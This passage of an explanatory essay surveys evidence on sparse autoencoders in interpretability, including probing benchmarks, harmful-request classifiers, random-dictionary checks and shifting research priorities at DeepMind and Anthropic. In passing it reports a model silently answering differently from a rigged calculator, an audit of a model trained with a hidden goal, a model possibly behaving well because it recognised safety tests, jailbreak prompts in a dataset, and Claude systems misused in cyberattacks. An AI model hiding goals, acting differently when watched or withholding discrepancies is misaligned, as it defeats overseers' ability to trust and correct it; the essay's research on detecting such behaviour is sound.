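However, the verbaliser was a copy of Haiku trained to exploit these errors, so the explanation could have come from what it learned in training rather than from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser can in principle infer more than an activation contains, and that nobody can trace a statement in the description to a particular part of the activation. An SAE unit's value comes from a simple calculation, which leaves much less room for invention, although the unit's label can still be wrong.

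With an SAE, a researcher can correct a bad label without retraining anything and test the new label on millions of tokens. An NLA generates a new description for each activation, with no fixed unit to test it against. It also takes far more compute, because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token is therefore impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, whereas an SAE can process every token.

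The two methods can also be used together. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with SAE units and found that a unit for numbers ending in 91 was already active when the model read the question. That unit influenced the answer more than a unit for the calculator's 92 did.

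## Whether the units account for the model's behaviour and beat simpler tools

Even if every unit in the dictionary has an accurate label, the labels describe only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs. The rest, which is the error in x = x̂ + error, has no units or labels, but the language model's later layers still receive it in normal operation. If much of the model's behaviour depends on the error, a list of units is a poor account of the model.

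### The cost of what is missing

The spliced-in loss gives a first measure of the damage. An increase from 2.0 to 2.1 sounds small. But loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, and it approaches a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose the curve for some model is:

```
loss = 1.7 + 0.3 / c^0.15
```

The model's loss is 2.0 with its full training compute and would be 2.1 with about 15% of it. An SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1 therefore leaves the model no better at prediction than one trained with 15% of the compute. For a weaker model on the same curve, with a loss of 3.0, the same increase would be equivalent to losing only about 40% of its training compute. If zeroing the residual stream gave the first model a loss of 12, the same SAE would score 99% on the older percentage measure.

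In 2024 Gao and colleagues found that splicing their largest SAE into GPT-4 gave it the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, said in a forum discussion that this was the best result he knew of, and guessed that most SAEs would fall between 1% and 10%, or lower. These are rough extrapolations from published scaling curves, because few papers gave enough information for an exact conversion. They also describe one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through units at several layers requires splicing in several SAEs, which may increase the loss further.

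Many features matter on only a few tokens, so an SAE could also miss most of them without raising the average loss much. In large models, loss may be an especially poor measure of what the SAE misses. If an SAE preserved only 5% of GPT-4's circuits, those might still be enough for most common predictions.

But losing 90% of the compute doesn't mean that 90% of the features are missing. An SAE that represented every feature slightly wrongly, for example because of shrinkage, could cause a similar loss. Others in the discussion accepted Bushnaq's way of measuring the loss but thought SAEs could still be useful tools.

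Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but may never bring it to zero. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a power law plus a constant best fits Gao and colleagues' results. Suppose the constant is 0.10 and the remaining error starts at 0.20 and halves with each tenfold increase in dictionary size. The total error then goes from 0.30 to 0.20 to 0.15 and never falls below 0.10. The constant part needs no explanation if it is random noise, but if it contains dense signals or curved representations like those described earlier, an SAE of any size would leave out part of what the model uses.

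Units can also fail to account for behaviour when researchers combine them into circuits. A useful circuit for a task should contain mostly the same parts across examples, and different parts from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks and five models. In circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. But switching off another task's circuit did about as much harm as switching off the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks, but that median was only 3.9%. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of units from SAEs and similar methods don't have both properties either.

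### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Reconstruction error would matter less if the units were useful for a practical task, such as detecting a concept with a probe. The standard probe, logistic regression, learns a weight for every coordinate of the activation, so it can fit accidental patterns when examples are few or badly labelled. A classifier restricted to a handful of meaningful SAE units is less able to fit such patterns, so it might do better even though the units contain no information that the activation lacks.

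*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers that use SAE units with baseline classifiers that use the model's activations directly. The 113 yes-or-no tasks included deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a tweet is happy. The baseline classifiers used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, and the SAE classifiers used the values of units computed from those activations. The researchers also made the tasks harder in ways that should favour SAEs, by giving the classifiers few examples, unequal numbers of positives and negatives, or wrong labels. In each setting, the SAE classifiers did worse on average than the baseline.

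SAE classifiers did worse than ordinary classifiers on average but better on some datasets, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether combining the two in ensembles would help. These ensembles did not consistently beat ensembles made only of ordinary classifiers.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had published a few months before. It also warns that reconstruction error, the usual basis for comparing SAE designs, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

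The units did reveal something about the data. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one unit tracked grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, many of which were wrong. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could also detect poor labels and accidental patterns, for example by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages it scored highest.

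### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering models towards them. According to Peng and colleagues' position paper on discovering unknown concepts, the benchmark starts from a list of 500 concepts and uses a language model to write texts with and without each one. On Gemma 2 2B, four baselines detected the concepts better than the SAE did. These included logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

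Wu and colleagues tested steering by giving the model an ordinary request, such as "where should I visit today?", and trying to make its answer include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used another model to judge whether the answer was fluent, responded to the request and included the concept. To steer with the SAE, they increased the value of the unit that best predicted the concept's presence. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, as did fine-tuning the model on answers that contained it.

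The Golden Gate Bridge experiment had already shown that a unit can change what a model writes. AxBench compares this way of steering a model with alternatives such as prompting. Developers have trained language models to follow written requests, so a unit could match one of the model's features exactly and still steer less well than a prompt.

AxBench also puts SAEs at a disadvantage by choosing units based on the text they fire on. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later improved on this practice by excluding units with weak effects. Peng and colleagues cite their work among several newer results that make SAEs more competitive, especially when cost matters. SAEs also compete with methods that need no dictionary, such as Shone and Dunlap's steering with single neurons.

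### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported results on detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, a task with obvious practical value. They cared most about prompts unlike those in training. They expected a classifier based on a few units for concepts such as danger and violence to work better on these prompts because it would ignore accidental patterns.

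The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar set 3,850. Harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's safeguards, and the unfamiliar set used jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. Some prompts made a harmless request about harmful text, such as counting its words, so a classifier that only detected alarming vocabulary would get them wrong.

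An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on a set of unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used one SAE unit could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 units did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The Gemma Scope SAEs had learned from ordinary text, so they may have lacked units for conversations. Training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of its units. These performed worse than a probe on the original activations, by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. So the SAE's error contains some information that makes a probe for harmful intent more reliable.

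This comparison may be slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used SAE units to clean the data. One of the units that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. Without the cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and then failed on new prompts.

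Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE classifiers did badly. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case a good SAE would have no unit for it and the linear probe would be combining many other concepts. Or the model may have one that the SAE failed to learn. The first explanation is compatible with the view that SAE units are the model's features, but the second counts against it, at least for current SAEs.

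Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Even a perfect dictionary might not help, because the experiment also relies on the assumption that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Marks would also count a linear probe as an ordinary machine-learning baseline if nobody uses its direction to understand the model. If SAEs lost to such a probe, that would be evidence that interpretability in general is less necessary for the task, not evidence about SAEs in particular.

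A DeepMind researcher replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implies the SAE did not find the right concepts. After the experiment, the team was less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, which supports Marks's objection. But the SAEs' failure is still a practical problem for anyone who hoped to monitor harmful intent by watching one or two units.

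Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind decided to give less priority to basic research on SAEs because of several results together. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge from models and at detecting deception. SAEs had succeeded in some proper comparisons, but mostly on simple concepts or in unusual settings. The team thought that if SAEs were a great advance, tasks where they won should be easier to find. They did not abandon the method, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

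### Dictionaries of random directions

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that a good score means the SAE has learned something. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this assumption, first with artificial data and then with partly random dictionaries.

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and came from 3,200 known directions, with 20 present on average. By the interference formula used earlier, an absent feature typically gives a false reading √(20/100), or about 0.45, times as large as the signal from a present one. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE still recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a unit whose cosine similarity with them was above 0.8.

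In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The experiment left out correlations between features, which real features may have, but it shows that an SAE can have the correct size and sparsity and reconstruct activations fairly well, yet still miss most of the directions that produced them.

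For the second test, the researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 units on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at random values. The second kept the encoder weights fixed at random values, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. The third allowed the decoder directions to change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

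The causal-editing test, RAVEL, measures whether changing units can alter one fact about an entity without altering others. For example, researchers might replace some of the unit values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. A training procedure selects which units to replace. In the table, the variance figures come from JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160, and the editing figures come from BatchTopK SAEs at several sparsities.

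| Dictionary | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.60 | 0.63 |

An SAE whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points does about as well as the fully trained SAE, and its labels score nearly as high. But this limit still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These units can therefore learn a great deal about the model, although most would fall short of the 0.7 that researchers usually require for a match.

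The fully random directions are a stricter comparison, and they did clearly worse on both measures, so training the directions does matter on these tests. Sparse probing showed no such difference. When a classifier could use only the single best unit, the SAE with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one, and the SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. Among tens of thousands of units, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A random decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn, so its units can become good detectors even if the directions they write are meaningless.

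This weakens some of the evidence for calling the units features. Searching a dictionary for a unit that detects sentiment, and finding one, does not show that the model has a corresponding feature, because the same search might have succeeded with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and recommends the restricted versions as a standard comparison for new designs.

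### Judging SAEs by their use

In response to these results, many researchers stopped asking whether the units are the model's own. One participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that may not be real. Marks agreed and said he already treated SAEs this way. He thought the people with most reason to change their minds were those who had hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan to make models safe by listing everything they represent. That plan requires a dictionary that is complete and faithful to the model's computation, while a less complete or less faithful one may be enough for other purposes.

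In December 2025 DeepMind's team made this attitude a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which resemble the problems they eventually want to solve.

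The policy also includes what the team calls method minimalism. Researchers should begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and try something more complex, such as an SAE, only when these fail. The team still welcomes exploratory work, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether it found anything.

One of the two main objections came from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who argued that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, in this argument, could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the other objection, that a field which rewards performance will keep whatever beats the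 baselines, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model.

The experiments above give some support to the second objection, because how useful an SAE is can differ from how faithfully it describes the model. An SAE with random decoder directions can match a trained one at probing without having learned what the model represents. A faithful SAE could still lose to a linear probe, since the probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly the concept it has to detect. A team that only needs a good detector can reasonably ignore whether the SAE is faithful, but faithfulness matters if the goal is to predict what a model will do in a situation that no proxy task resembles.

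### Concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues think the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks. In AxBench and the probing studies, someone names a concept and the method has to detect it or make the model express it. Good methods already exist for such tasks. SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts, because they provide a long list of candidates that nobody had to think of in advance.

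A concept is "unknown" here if researchers don't know that it predicts the outcome they are studying, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, they may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. To find such a pattern, researchers run an SAE over the headlines, look for units whose values predict the number of clicks, and have a language model label those units. Each label is then a hypothesis that they can test on other headlines. Movva and colleagues, whom Peng and colleagues cite, did this for headlines and for speeches in the US Congress, where they looked for concepts that predict a speaker's party. The units they found in the speeches include ones for criticism of Congress for inaction, tax cuts for the wealthy, and people named Katie or Kathryn.

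SAEs can still be useful for discovering hypotheses despite many of the faults described in earlier sections. A hypothesis based on a wrong label should fail when someone checks it against new text without the SAE. Another seed might produce a different list of hypotheses, but this matters little if both lists contain useful ones. A missing unit is harder to deal with, because nobody will notice that a hypothesis is absent from the list.

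The second kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues discuss is about the model rather than the text. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers used a related method to look for the concepts that a Claude model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of poetry. A plausible label is not enough evidence for this kind of discovery, so researchers also have to change the units and check whether the model's answer changes as expected.

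SAE units can also help when people know which concept they want to remove but have no labelled examples that isolate it. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on their gender. If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, the data cannot show which cue the classifier should use. Marks and colleagues read the labels and examples of SAE units to find the ones in the classifier that responded to gender, then switched those units off. A linear probe for gender would have needed examples that separated gender from profession.

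The units helped because people could understand them, so this tests their meaning better than choosing units by their scores does. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks agreed that this showed the task was easier than it had seemed, and said he was less confident the method would work on harder cases. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because researchers willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

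### Audits of Claude models

In alignment audits, researchers look for unwanted goals or behaviour in a model, so they may need to find concepts nobody specified in advance. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with the Claude model from the previous section, which had learned to add chocolate to recipes. Four teams that didn't know about its training tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other tools.

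This shows that units can point auditors towards something they didn't know to look for, but not that auditors need them. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and needs no access to the model's activations, was a good alternative. He concludes that understanding the training data was easier than his team had realised. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' later experiment on the same model, the dictionary had a unit for chocolate, a symptom of the hidden goal, but none for the goal itself.

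A second audit examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, lists this work among the cases that influenced his thinking. He was impressed by how much Anthropic's researchers could learn with simple steering. The case supports looking inside models, since a model's answers alone may not reveal why it behaves well. It offers less support for SAEs, because researchers can get a steering direction by comparing a model's activations on two sets of prompts.

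The rigged calculator from the previous section is a better example of what a unit can add. The written description had given the researchers a specific claim to check, and the value of the unit for numbers ending in 91 was evidence that didn't depend on another language model's account of the activation. One case is weak evidence of how often the dictionary will have the right unit.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

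On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had produced *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, announced a change in priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

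Most of the reasons for changing priorities concern the models and the work that needs doing, and they would be good reasons even if SAEs had worked as well as their supporters hoped. Claude and other systems had misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and someone had to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its output may miss more of what it is doing.

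Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on translation tools such as natural language autoencoders, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

This part of the decision bears on SAEs because the group that had done most to scale them up no longer expects a full decomposition soon enough to organise its work around one. That judgement concerns completeness, as well as the harder task of explaining how components interact, which even a perfect dictionary would leave undone. It gives no reason to think that the Arabic unit or the Golden Gate Bridge unit is an artifact. SAE research at Anthropic also continued after priorities began to shift. The company's research notes for June 2026 include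 a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, from its Fellows Program.
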